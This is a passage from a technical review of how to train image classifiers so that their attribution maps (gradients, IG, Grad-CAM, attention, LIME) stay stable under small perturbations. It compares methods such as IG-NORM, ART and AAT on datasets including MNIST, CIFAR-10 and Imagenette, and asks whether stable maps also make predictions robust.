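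The adversarial training baseline was also weak. For ResNet-50, it allowed perturbations of only 0.0001 on standardized images, far less than a single grey level. The perturbed image therefore has almost the same loss as the clean one, and the stated objective, which adds the two losses, does little more than double the learning rate. If the code did the same, the drop in sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21 may be partly a learning-rate effect. Either way, the result is weak evidence about adversarial training at the usual strength.

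A more serious concern is that the attack may have been too weak. Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured sensitivity to random perturbations. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the attack changed the map more than random noise did (0.61 against 0.23). For the network with the large learning rate, the attack changed the map less than random noise did (0.10 against 0.15), and explicit regularization gave nearly the same two scores. A search for the worst perturbation should change the map at least as much as a random perturbation of the same size, so unless the random perturbations were larger, the attack missed perturbations that were much worse.

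One possible explanation is the lack of softplus. Between kinks, the gradient of each class score in a ReLU network is constant, so the direction of a log-probability map can change only as the probabilities of the wrong classes shift relative to one another. The attack follows that change but gets no signal from the kinks. Some of the sixfold improvement may therefore come from the search working less well on the flatter network. The random-noise scores, which do not have this problem, also improved, but only by about a third, from 0.23 to 0.15.

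Results on smaller images were mixed. The table gives the sensitivity of gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger images but few labelled training examples.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Explicit | Adversarial | SAM | Large learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, small transformer | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
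| STL-10, ResNet-34 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| STL-10, small transformer | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Only the larger learning rate and adversarial training lowered sensitivity in all four cases. Adversarial training did better than the larger learning rate on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and explicit regularization made that network's maps considerably less stable. The larger learning rate brought the smallest improvement on the STL-10 transformer. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of training data, but the learning rate also rose much less there, from 0.05 to 0.1, and the rate for the final layer fell.

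All this evidence comes from small datasets, and Mehrpanah and colleagues leave full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work. They tested several attribution methods, but the benefit often did not extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. They also did not report top-k intersection or Kendall's correlation, so their scores cannot be compared with those for IG-NORM, ART or AAT.

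A direct comparison would need to tune the ordinary network's learning rate as carefully as λ. It could also test whether the two approaches work together. Ivankay and colleagues trained their ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a learning rate of 0.01, then fine-tuned it with AAT at 0.0001. The lower rate may lose whatever stability a larger one would provide, although the theory does not cover Adam, the optimizer they used.

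Fine-tuning with AAT has the practical advantage that it can start from an already trained network, whereas the experiments with large learning rates all started from random weights. For a large pretrained model, repeating the original training could take more compute than briefly fine-tuning with a compute-intensive loss.

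## Does stability trained for one attribution method carry over to others?

An attribution loss targets one kind of map, but the network's users may explain it with another. In tests so far, stability has usually carried over between maps built from input gradients, though with clear exceptions, and has often failed to carry over to maps built from a transformer's attention weights. There appears to be no published test, on a network trained with an attribution loss, of LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, which explain a prediction by removing parts of the input.

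### From gradients to IG, and back

Suppose that moving the input by δ changes the input gradient by at most L‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and the constant L measures input curvature. With a black baseline, the IG map is x ⊙ ḡ(x), where ḡ(x) is the average gradient along the path to x and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The change in the map then splits into two parts:

IG(x + δ) − IG(x) = x ⊙ [ḡ(x + δ) − ḡ(x)] + δ ⊙ ḡ(x + δ)

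The paths to x and x + δ both start at the black picture and move apart steadily. A fraction α of the way along, they are only αδ apart, so their gradients differ by at most αL‖δ‖. The average of α from 0 to 1 is ½, which gives

‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖ ≤ ‖x‖∞ · L‖δ‖/2 + ‖δ‖∞ · ‖ḡ(x + δ)‖

Here ‖x‖∞ is the largest pixel value and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first term is at most half the limit on the change in the gradient itself. The second term is small for small perturbations, about 3% of the length of the average gradient at ε = 8/255.

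Stable gradients should therefore make IG maps stable too, but the constant L must hold along the whole path from the black image to the input, and most attribution losses act only near the training images. The bound also limits only the size of the change in the map, so a small change can still reorder pixels with nearly equal attributions.

Stable IG maps, however, do not imply stable gradients. For example, h(x) = x + sin(100x)/100 is a straight line with a fine ripple. Its gradient, 1 + cos(100x), can fall from 2 to 0 over a step of 0.031. By completeness, the IG score with a baseline of 0 is h(x) − h(0), which changes by only 0.031 over the same step.

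With two features, the gradient's ranking of the features can also reverse. Let f(x₁, x₂) = h(x₁) + h(x₂). The gradient is (2, 0) at (0.942, 0.660) and becomes (0, 2) when both features increase by 0.031. The IG map barely changes, from (0.942, 0.660) to (0.974, 0.691). AAT penalizes a drop in the correlation between IG maps, so it would not penalize this perturbation.

### ART and AAT on other maps

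ART trains the input gradient, but its main tests used IG. Singh and colleagues also ran IFIA on two other attribution maps of their CIFAR-10 networks, the plain gradient and GradSHAP. GradSHAP averages gradients at random points between a set of baselines and noisy copies of the image, then multiplies by the difference from the baseline. The table gives top-100 intersection and Kendall's correlation.

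| Map | Ordinary | ART |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 40.3% / 0.49 | 92.9% / 0.92 |
| Plain gradient | 13.7% / 0.10 | 76.1% / 0.70 |
| GradSHAP | 4.5% / 0.17 | 48.3% / 0.62 |

ART made all three maps much more stable and beat adversarial training on the two additional maps. But a network that keeps 93% of its top pixels in one map keeps fewer than half in another, so one map's score doesn't show how stable the network's explanations are in general. ART trains the plain gradient map, yet that map was less stable than IG. This fits the bound, since IG averages gradients along a path.

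GradSHAP also averages gradients, so its low score needs another explanation. If each GradSHAP map used fresh random samples, two maps of the same unperturbed image would differ, and some of the measured instability would be sampling noise.

AAT trains IG maps, so it offers a rough test in the opposite direction. On MNIST, it raised the top-50 intersection of IG maps from 43% to 76% and their Kendall correlation from 0.10 to 0.72. Ivankay and colleagues also attacked plain saliency maps in their experiment with seven kinds of starting weights. Averaged over the seven, AAT raised the top-50 intersection of these maps from 18% to 36%, but their Kendall correlation only from 0.13 to 0.25. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the theory that stability trained on IG need not extend to the gradient.

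### Six gradient-based maps

The broadest comparison comes from Mehrpanah and colleagues, who used a large learning rate to reduce input curvature and tested six kinds of map. Besides plain gradients and IG, they tested

- **input × gradient**, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value
- **Grad-CAM**, which makes a coarse map from a late layer, giving more weight to the parts of the layer with larger gradients for the class
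- **DeepLIFT**, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline and passes the differences back to the pixels
- **guided backpropagation**, which computes the gradient but discards negative signals at every ReLU.

The table shows how far an attack turned each map, first with the ordinary learning rate and then with the larger one. As before, 0 means the map kept its direction.

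| Network and dataset | Gradient | Input × gradient | IG | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | Guided backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Imagenette | 0.61 → 0.10 | 0.12 → 0.04 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.01 |
| ResNet-34, STL-10 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → 0.24 | 0.35 → 0.23 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.05 |
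| Small transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 → 0.15 | 0.30 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.21 → 0.15 |
| Small transformer, STL-10 | 0.69 → 0.65 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.09 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.45 |

On Imagenette, the larger learning rate made all six of ResNet-50's maps more stable. Elsewhere, the improvement in plain gradients always extended to input × gradient but often not to the other maps. IG became more stable in only two of the five networks.

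The IG results are surprising because stable gradients should help IG. The larger learning rate may have reduced curvature near the images but not along the rest of the path from the baseline. Another possible reason is that the score measures the map's direction, while the bound limits the size of the change. If the IG map became shorter, a smaller change could still turn it further. R2ET, which trains the ranking of gradient scores, had earlier also produced less stable IG maps on the Adult dataset.

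A harmful effect can carry over too. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, explicit curvature regularization raised the sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.35 to 0.57, Grad-CAM from 0.27 to 0.55, and guided backpropagation from 0.16 to 0.43. The sensitivity of IG hardly changed, from 0.11 to 0.13. The regularizer penalizes the size of the gradient, and a smaller gradient changes direction more easily, which may explain the increases.

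Adversarial training had a more consistent effect on IG, lowering its sensitivity in all five networks. For the STL-10 transformer, for example, IG's sensitivity fell from 0.39 to 0.26, whereas the larger learning rate had raised it. Completeness, the requirement that IG scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline, may help explain this, since adversarial training keeps the output steadier.

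As with some of the plain-gradient scores, the attack may have been too weak to settle these comparisons. On the ordinary ResNet-50, random noise changed the IG map by 0.20, while the attack changed it by 0.10. The same happened with input × gradient (0.25 against 0.12) and guided backpropagation (0.07 against 0.03). The plain-gradient and Grad-CAM scores on that network do not have this problem, because the attack changed those maps more than the noise did.

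Under random noise, the larger learning rate made four of ResNet-50's six maps more stable, but Grad-CAM (0.01 to 0.05) and guided backpropagation (0.07 to 0.11) became slightly less stable. For the larger vision transformer on Imagenette, sensitivity to noise fell from 0.05 to 0.01 for plain gradients, input × gradient and guided backpropagation. Its other three maps started at 0.01 or below, so they had almost no room to improve.

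Wang and colleagues designed a curvature penalty, Smooth Surface Regularization, to stabilize all gradient-based maps at once. They also found that maps differ in stability even without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, was more stable than both saliency maps and Integrated Gradients (IG).

### Why attention maps behave differently

In a vision transformer, each attention layer mixes information between the patches of an image. For every patch, the layer scores each other patch and uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Some people read these weights as an explanation of which parts of the image the network uses. An attention map can show the weights from the last layer or their average over layers. Attention rollout and attention flow trace how information passes through all the layers. Rollout multiplies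 the layers' weights together, while flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes in a network.

Attention weights are intermediate values that the network computes to make its prediction, whereas a gradient map consists of derivatives of the prediction. Low curvature keeps those derivatives steady, but it does not directly limit how steeply the attention weights change with the image.

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the difference by entropy, which measures how evenly a layer spreads its attention. For attention weights aᵢ, entropy is −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ. It is zero if one patch receives all the attention and highest if every patch receives the same amount. With four patches, two maps that put all their attention on different patches are a Euclidean distance of 1.41 apart. If entropy has to stay high, the maps might be limited to, for example, (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2),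 which are only 0.28 apart. Their theorem shows more generally that the lower the minimum entropy a layer can reach, the further an attack could in principle move its attention map.

A larger learning rate can lower this minimum entropy. Attention scores come from products of learned weight matrices, which grew with the learning rate in Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments, and larger scores make softmax more extreme. Scores of 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while scores five times as large give 0.993 and 0.007. An attack that swaps the two larger scores moves the attention map by a Euclidean distance of 1.40, compared with 0.65 for the smaller ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Zhai and colleagues that the minimum entropy falls roughly exponentially as these matrices grow. A larger learning rate, which flattens the class score, can therefore make attention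 less stable.

The theorem gives an upper bound on how far the attention map could move, but it does not predict how far a small perturbation will move it, because the proof covers every map with enough entropy, whether or not a tiny change to the image could produce it. A layer that can focus sharply might still change its focus only slowly as the image changes. The claim that curvature reduction fails to carry over because of entropy therefore depends on the experiments.

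To test the role of softmax, Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained transformers with unnormalized kernel attention. This applies the smooth function GELU to the vectors that produce the scores, multiplies the results and uses the products directly as weights, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. The table shows sensitivity to attack on Imagenette, and its last column is for maps that combine attention with gradients.

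| Attention | Training | Last layer | Mean | Rollout | Flow | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| | Explicit regularization | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| | Adversarial | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| | Large learning rate | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Kernel | Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
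| | Explicit regularization | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| | Large learning rate | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

With softmax, explicit regularization raised the sensitivity of rollout from 0.12 to 0.30 and of flow from 0.19 to 0.40. The larger learning rate had a similar effect, although both training methods had made the plain gradients of vision transformers on this dataset more stable.

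Average entropy fits this pattern. It was 5.26 for the ordinary network, close to the maximum of 5.27, and fell to about 5.0 with the two methods that made rollout and flow less stable. Adversarial training kept it at 5.27 and made the maps slightly more stable. But attention this even gives little information about which patches matter, so the most stable maps in the softmax half of the table may also be the least informative. Raising the softmax temperature, which evens out the weights after training, has the same drawback.

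The results on CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile with the entropy explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared seven versions of a small softmax transformer, six trained in different ways and one made by changing the ordinary network's activation function after training. All seven had an average entropy of 4.1588, yet the sensitivity of their last-layer maps ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The larger learning rate lowered this sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.00, although rollout became slightly worse. The theorem concerns the lowest entropy an attack could reach, not the average entropy on clean images. In one published example, an attack collapsed a diffuse softmax map onto a single patch. Average entropy is therefore a poor guide to how far an attack can move the map.

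Kernel attention solved only part of the problem. With kernel attention on Imagenette, the larger learning rate made last-layer, rollout and flow maps more stable, but it left the mean unchanged and made maps that include gradients less stable. The kernel networks were also more sensitive to begin with, and even after the improvement their last-layer map had a sensitivity of 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary softmax network. On STL-10, the larger learning rate raised the sensitivity of rollout from 0.12 to 0.61 even with kernel attention.

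The repair also worked only with GELU, so removing the normalization is evidently not enough. Mehrpanah and colleagues do not explain why similar functions, such as softplus, failed. They present kernel attention as a test of their explanation, not as a finished remedy, and a network that adopts this new attention mechanism cannot reuse pretrained weights.

### LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion

Many popular explanation methods do not use gradients at all. Occlusion covers one part of the input and records how much the prediction drops. LIME removes many random combinations of parts and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. KernelSHAP does something similar to estimate Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all possible combinations of the other features. (GradSHAP shares part of its name with KernelSHAP but depends on gradients, so ART's result for GradSHAP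 is not evidence about KernelSHAP.)

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out what makes such maps stable. Suppose the model's output changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the method replaces removed features with fixed baseline values. A perturbation δ then changes the prediction for any combination of remaining features by at most K‖δ‖. An occlusion score is the difference between two such predictions, so it changes by at most 2K‖δ‖. A Shapley value is an average of such differences and has the same limit. For a map with d features,

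‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖ ≤ 2√d · K · ‖δ‖

The result for LIME depends on its settings. The limit is looser for methods that replace removed features with values that are likely given the remaining ones, because a perturbation can also change which values are likely.

The stability of occlusion scores depends on the model's steepness, K, while that of gradient maps depends on its curvature, L. The rippled line's gradient swings between 0 and 2, but its occlusion score with a baseline of 0 equals its IG score and changes by only 0.031. Conversely, a steep linear model has no curvature, yet a small perturbation can greatly change its occlusion scores.

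This suggests that some training methods are more likely to carry over than others. Adversarial training and IG-NORM both limit how much the loss can change near an image, so they should reduce steepness there. AAT and ART mainly constrain the direction of a map, so there is less reason to expect them to affect LIME or KernelSHAP. Even for adversarial training and IG-NORM, the effect is uncertain, because removal-based methods query the network on images with parts missing. These images lie far outside the perturbation balls used in training, and the network may be steep there. Lin and colleagues credit Slack and colleagues with showing that two models that agree on all realistic inputs can still receive different attributions if the removal step produces unrealistic inputs.

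Their experiments support the role of steepness but do not use attribution losses. They trained networks with increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that tends to make a model less steep. Shapley maps became more stable on a table of wine measurements and on MNIST. They expect other methods that limit steepness to have a similar effect but did not test any.

In tests on networks without attribution training, removal-based maps were more stable than some gradient maps and less stable than others. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a maximum sensitivity, the largest change found in a map under small perturbations, of 0.92 for LIME, about 1.2 for IG, 1.45 for plain gradients and 0.73 for SmoothGrad. LIME scored 80 image regions instead of individual pixels, which may have lowered its sensitivity.

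Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the Model*, found the opposite for Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of a late layer one at a time. Under random noise on VGG-16, Ablation-CAM's maps changed by 0.62 and saliency maps by 0.18. But this measure scales each map by its highest score, so a blurry map with many high scores can change more in total than a sparse one.

The gap in the evidence exists because the standard attacks need the gradient of the map, which LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion do not readily provide. Han and colleagues left such methods out of their targeted attacks for this reason. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021), which proposes training for stable explanations, excludes LIME and SHAP and covers only gradient-based maps. Ivankay and colleagues listed occlusion as future work and suggested estimating the missing gradients.

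Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for harmful perturbations without gradients. They used Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. They allowed 200 trials per search for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute. The same search could be used to compare an ordinary network with one trained by ART or AAT. But 40 trials over thousands of pixels would probably miss the worst perturbations, so a good score would be weak evidence of robustness.

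## Does training for stable maps also make predictions robust?

Training for stable attribution maps can also make predictions robust, depending on what the loss constrains. On MNIST, a network trained with IG-NORM still classified 81% of images correctly under an attack on its predictions, while a network trained with AAT classified none correctly. Both losses made the attribution maps more stable, and both measure classification on clean images only. But IG-NORM limits the size of the attributions, while AAT only keeps the maps correlated.

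### What completeness guarantees

Singh and colleagues used completeness to connect stable maps with stable predictions. The baseline's score is the same for the original image x and the perturbed image x̃, so the changes in the IG scores add up to the change in the class score F. Since a sum of changes cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values,

|F(x̃) − F(x)| ≤ ‖IG(x̃) − IG(x)‖₁

A class score can therefore change by no more than the L1 change in its map. If the attributions of three pixels change by −0.5, −0.3 and +0.1, the L1 change is 0.9 and the class score falls by 0.7.

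The prediction depends on which class score is highest, so limiting the change in one score does not protect it. Suppose the correct class has a score of 5 and its closest rival a score of 3, a margin of 2. If each class's map changes by at most 0.9 in L1 norm, the correct score stays at or above 4.1 and the rival's at or below 3.9, so the prediction holds. If the limit applies only to the correct class's map, the rival's score could rise to 4.5 and overtake the correct score. In general, for every rival, the limits on its map and the correct class's map must add up to less than the margin between their scores.

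The size of the change therefore matters only relative to the margin. Multiplying every class score by ten makes the maps, their changes and the margins ten times as large but does not alter any prediction.

IG-NORM needs only one map because it attributes the classification loss, which depends on all the class scores. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The prediction is correct whenever p is above ½, or equivalently whenever the loss is below about 0.69. If the clean loss is 0.1, an IG-NORM penalty below 0.59 throughout the perturbation ball keeps the loss below 0.69, so every prediction in the ball is correct.

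Chen and colleagues reported penalties between 10 and 20 on MNIST, far too large for this guarantee. These figures may be totals for a training batch of 50 images, which would better fit the network's 98.7% accuracy and would make the penalty only 0.2 to 0.4 per image. Training with this penalty can still help without a guarantee, because it shrinks the loss gradient and so reduces how much a small perturbation can raise the loss.

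### Why correlated maps are not enough

Correlation and cosine losses set no limit on the L1 change because they don't depend on the map's overall scale. Suppose an attack halves every attribution, turning (6, 3, 1) into (3, 1.5, 0.5), an L1 change of 5. Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity and Kendall's correlation between the two maps are all 1, so the correlation loss is zero, and the top features stay the same. But if the baseline's score is zero, the class score has fallen from 10 to 5, and the model now predicts a rival class whose score stayed at 7.

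Another weakness of AAT is that its training search stops once the predicted class changes, so a network whose predictions flip easily could have a smaller penalty.

The argument against correlation losses does not fully apply to ART, which trains the angle between the gradient and the image. In a linear model without a bias term, that angle helps determine the distance to the decision boundary.

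### Clean and perturbed classification losses

The MNIST results compare both kinds of penalty, with and without perturbed images in the classification loss. The last two columns give adversarial accuracy in percent.

| Training | Images in classification loss | Penalty on maps | IG-NORM paper | AAT paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | None | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| Adversarial | Perturbed | None | 92.5 | 92.7 |
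| IG-NORM | Clean | Size | 81.4 | |
| IG-SUM-NORM | Perturbed | Size | 88.2 | |
| AAT | Clean | Correlation | | 0.0 |
| AdvAAT | Perturbed | Correlation | | 77.1 |

When the classification loss is computed on clean images, the size penalty gives most of the protection that adversarial training does, but the correlation penalty gives none, so AdvAAT's protection must come mainly from training on perturbed images. AdvAAT's adversarial accuracy is 16 points lower than that of plain adversarial training in the same paper, so adding the correlation term appears to have made predictions less robust.

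Both papers used small convolutional networks and allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel, but their training and tests differed, so the comparison is not controlled. Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM with a 40-step search and tested it with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Ivankay and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary network with a seven-step search and tested it with 40 steps and three restarts. IG-NORM was tested with the longer attack, so an easier test probably does not explain its lead, but its more thorough training search might explain part of it.

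AAT's score of zero also depends on the starting weights. When Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks with seven ways of choosing those weights, the AAT networks scored between 4.3% and 9.1%, while the ordinary networks all scored 0.0%. AAT may therefore provide a little protection, but much less than IG-NORM.

The results of Ivankay and colleagues on other datasets are similar.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | AAT | AdvAAT |
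|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.0 | 69.9 | 0.01 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 43.9 | 0.4 | 24.9 |
| GTSRB | 14.7 | 66.7 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.02 | 61.1 |

On Restricted ImageNet, AAT kept 91% of the top pixels in place under an attribution attack, but the model misclassified almost every image when the attack targeted its predictions. GTSRB is the only dataset here where AAT clearly made predictions more robust.

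The size penalties did better on the other datasets too. The table also includes CACR + WACR, the pair of regularizers by Sarkar and colleagues, who compute the classification loss on perturbed images.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | CACR + WACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 73.0 | 66.0 | 70.3 | 71.6 |
| GTSRB | 21.1 | 83.2 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 82.3 |
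| Flower | 0.0 | 41.9 | 24.3 | 47.1 | 51.5 |

Predictions from IG-NORM networks are always much more robust than those from ordinary training, but less robust than those from adversarial training. Chen and colleagues describe the robustness of their networks' predictions as comparable to that of adversarial training and "sometimes even better", but it was better only for IG-SUM-NORM on Flower, by seven photographs in a test set of 136. CACR + WACR leads adversarial training by 13 photographs on Flower, and by six with a larger network (74.3% against 69.9%). All three results favor attribution penalties, but a single dataset this small is weak evidence that they improve on adversarial training.

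### How much of ART's robustness comes from its maps?

Singh and colleagues tested ART with 40 steps of PGD and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 44.07 | 37.58 |
| SVHN | 0.0 | 50.12 | 43.56 |
| GTSRB | 19.9 | 87.49 | 84.66 |
| Flower | 0.0 | 69.85 | 33.08 |

ART's adversarial accuracy is within seven points of adversarial training's on three datasets but less than half as high on Flower. The two methods' maps were about equally stable on Flower, each keeping roughly 80% of the top pixels, so two networks can have similar attributional robustness and very different adversarial accuracy.

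ART computes its classification loss on perturbed images, so the network learns to classify images that an attack has altered. Its robustness therefore comes partly from this training, not only from stable maps.

The alignment term probably contributes as well. Singh and colleagues compared several penalties on CIFAR-10. Networks penalized for the change in the gradient or for its Euclidean distance from the image had adversarial accuracies of 15% and 17%, while those trained with cosine distance, alone or in a triplet loss, reached 36% to 38%. Training on perturbed images alone does not explain that difference. But changing the penalty also changes which perturbed images the search finds, so the experiment does not fully separate the two causes.

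Ganz and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they trained gradients to point towards representatives of each class without using perturbed images. They reported robustness comparable to adversarial training, and better results when training data were scarce or when they trained vision transformers from scratch. Their targets specify the direction each class's gradient should have, which gives the network much more information than requiring the map to stay the same.

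ART can also complement adversarial training. When Singh and colleagues added the classification loss to ART's search, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 52.3%, eight points higher than with adversarial training, while clean accuracy was two points lower. They reported this result only for the 40-step attack. The network's maps were less stable than those of standard ART.

The comparison also depends on the kind of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, ART was about as robust as adversarial training when each pixel could change by less than 4/255. When the whole perturbation was instead limited to a Euclidean length of 1, ART scored 39.7% and adversarial training 29.7%. Under a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, the scores were 11.1% and 6.8%. CURE, an earlier method that reduces curvature, had higher adversarial accuracy than ART under a 20-step attack (41.4% against 37.7%),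 but lower clean accuracy (83.1% against 89.8%).

### Could the attacks have been too weak?

PGD follows the gradient of the classification loss. If that gradient is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction, the attack can miss harmful perturbations nearby. This problem, called gradient masking, is a particular concern for attribution losses because they are designed to reshape the gradients that the attack uses.

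Singh and colleagues checked ART for gradient masking on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 37.58% after 40 steps of the PGD attack, 37.42% after 100 and 37.18% after 500, so extra steps barely lowered it. This does not rule out masking, because an attack that follows a misleading gradient can also level off. They therefore tried SPSA, which doesn't need the network's gradient because it estimates a direction from the outputs for small random changes to the input. On 1,000 images, ART's accuracy under SPSA was 44.7%. If masking had caused PGD to miss easy attacks, SPSA should have lowered accuracy further than PGD did.

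ART also correctly classified 88% of images perturbed to fool an ordinary network and 73% of those perturbed to fool an adversarially trained one. Both attacks were weaker than attacking ART directly, so again there is no sign of gradient masking.

For IG-NORM, Chen and colleagues reported only PGD results. IG-NORM shrinks the very gradient that PGD follows, so a gradient-free test would be especially useful. (A small gradient is not necessarily a problem, since PGD uses only its sign, but it becomes one if the values round to zero.)

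AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is now a standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a varied set of attacks. It combines four:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size to raise the usual classification loss
- a second version that aims for particular wrong classes and uses gaps between class scores instead of the usual loss
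- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients.

There appear to be no published AutoAttack results for IG-NORM, ART or AAT, but results for another method suggest how much their accuracy might fall under that test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with the same network design and perturbation size that Singh and colleagues used, reached 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. A similar drop would leave ART at about 29%, though the actual drop could be larger or smaller. AAT's scores could fall very little because they are already near zero.

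The evidence from AutoAttack is more favorable to image-like gradients in general. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used it for all the main tests and found that aligning gradients with the edges in an image made predictions considerably more robust on the full ImageNet dataset. It also notes that Ganz and colleagues' method had helped only slightly on TinyImageNet, a smaller version. The target that gradients are aligned with seems to matter a great deal, and results on small datasets may not carry over to larger ones.

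### IG-NORM on harder photographs

A newer test of IG-NORM gave less favourable results than the original. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the method to train models on eight sets of photographs, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and attacked it with ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.02 (about 5/255).

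IG-NORM raised adversarial accuracy on two of the eight sets, from 38.5% to 76.5% on Caltech101 and from 9.8% to 36.0% at one camera location. It lowered accuracy on the other six by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Input-gradient regularization, the special case of IG-NORM with a single path segment, beat ordinary training on five of the eight.

The ten-step attack is weaker than the one in the original paper, so its strength cannot explain the disappointing results. Training time might, because Chen, Chen and colleagues trained for only 5,000 updates, whereas the original IG-NORM network was trained for 100,000 on MNIST, a much easier dataset. A size penalty might still protect predictions on realistic photographs, but the test shows that the MNIST result is a poor guide to what a short training run will achieve.

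The paper's own method, EGAT, kept between 42% and 98% accuracy on the same eight sets. It penalizes changes that attacks cause in the predicted probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps, and trains the maps to match a greyscale copy of the image. The comparison leaves out plain adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the map terms add.

### Noise, blur and fog

In ordinary use, noise or bad weather is more likely to corrupt an image than a deliberate attack is. Singh and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on 15 common kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The table shows percent accuracy for five of these kinds and the average over all 15.

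| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.2 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| Glass blur | 53.8 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.8 | 85.6 | 87.9 |
| Fog | 91.6 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| Low contrast | 87.6 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 75.1 | 79.9 | 82.3 |

ART was the most accurate of the three methods on 12 of the 15 kinds of corruption. Ordinary training was best on fog, changes in brightness and changes in contrast. ART's average lead over adversarial training was 2.3 points, almost the same as its 2.5-point lead on clean images. ART therefore seems to be slightly more accurate than adversarial training overall, but no more resistant to corruption.

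The gain over ordinary training is larger, especially for noise, but stable maps may not be the cause. ART adds random noise to every training image before its search begins, so the network has already been trained on noisy images.

### Which kind of robustness helps the other?

Ivankay and colleagues concluded that robust predictions make attributions more robust, but that the reverse is "only limitedly true". They based this on a comparison of AAT with AdvAAT. AAT's maps were almost as stable, but its adversarial accuracy was far lower on every dataset. They left a theoretical explanation to future work.

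Completeness seems to suggest the opposite. A small L1 change in the maps limits the change in the scores, but a steady score does not limit the change in its map, because large positive and negative changes can cancel. The conflict disappears once we distinguish the two meanings of a stable map. AAT's maps are stable in their correlation, which completeness does not connect to the prediction. IG-NORM penalizes size, and it made predictions more robust on all four of the original datasets, though on only two of the eight newer sets of photographs. The conclusion of Ivankay and colleagues is therefore well supported for correlation losses but too broad for attribution losses in general. (In one-layer models, IG-NORM and adversarial training even coincide.)

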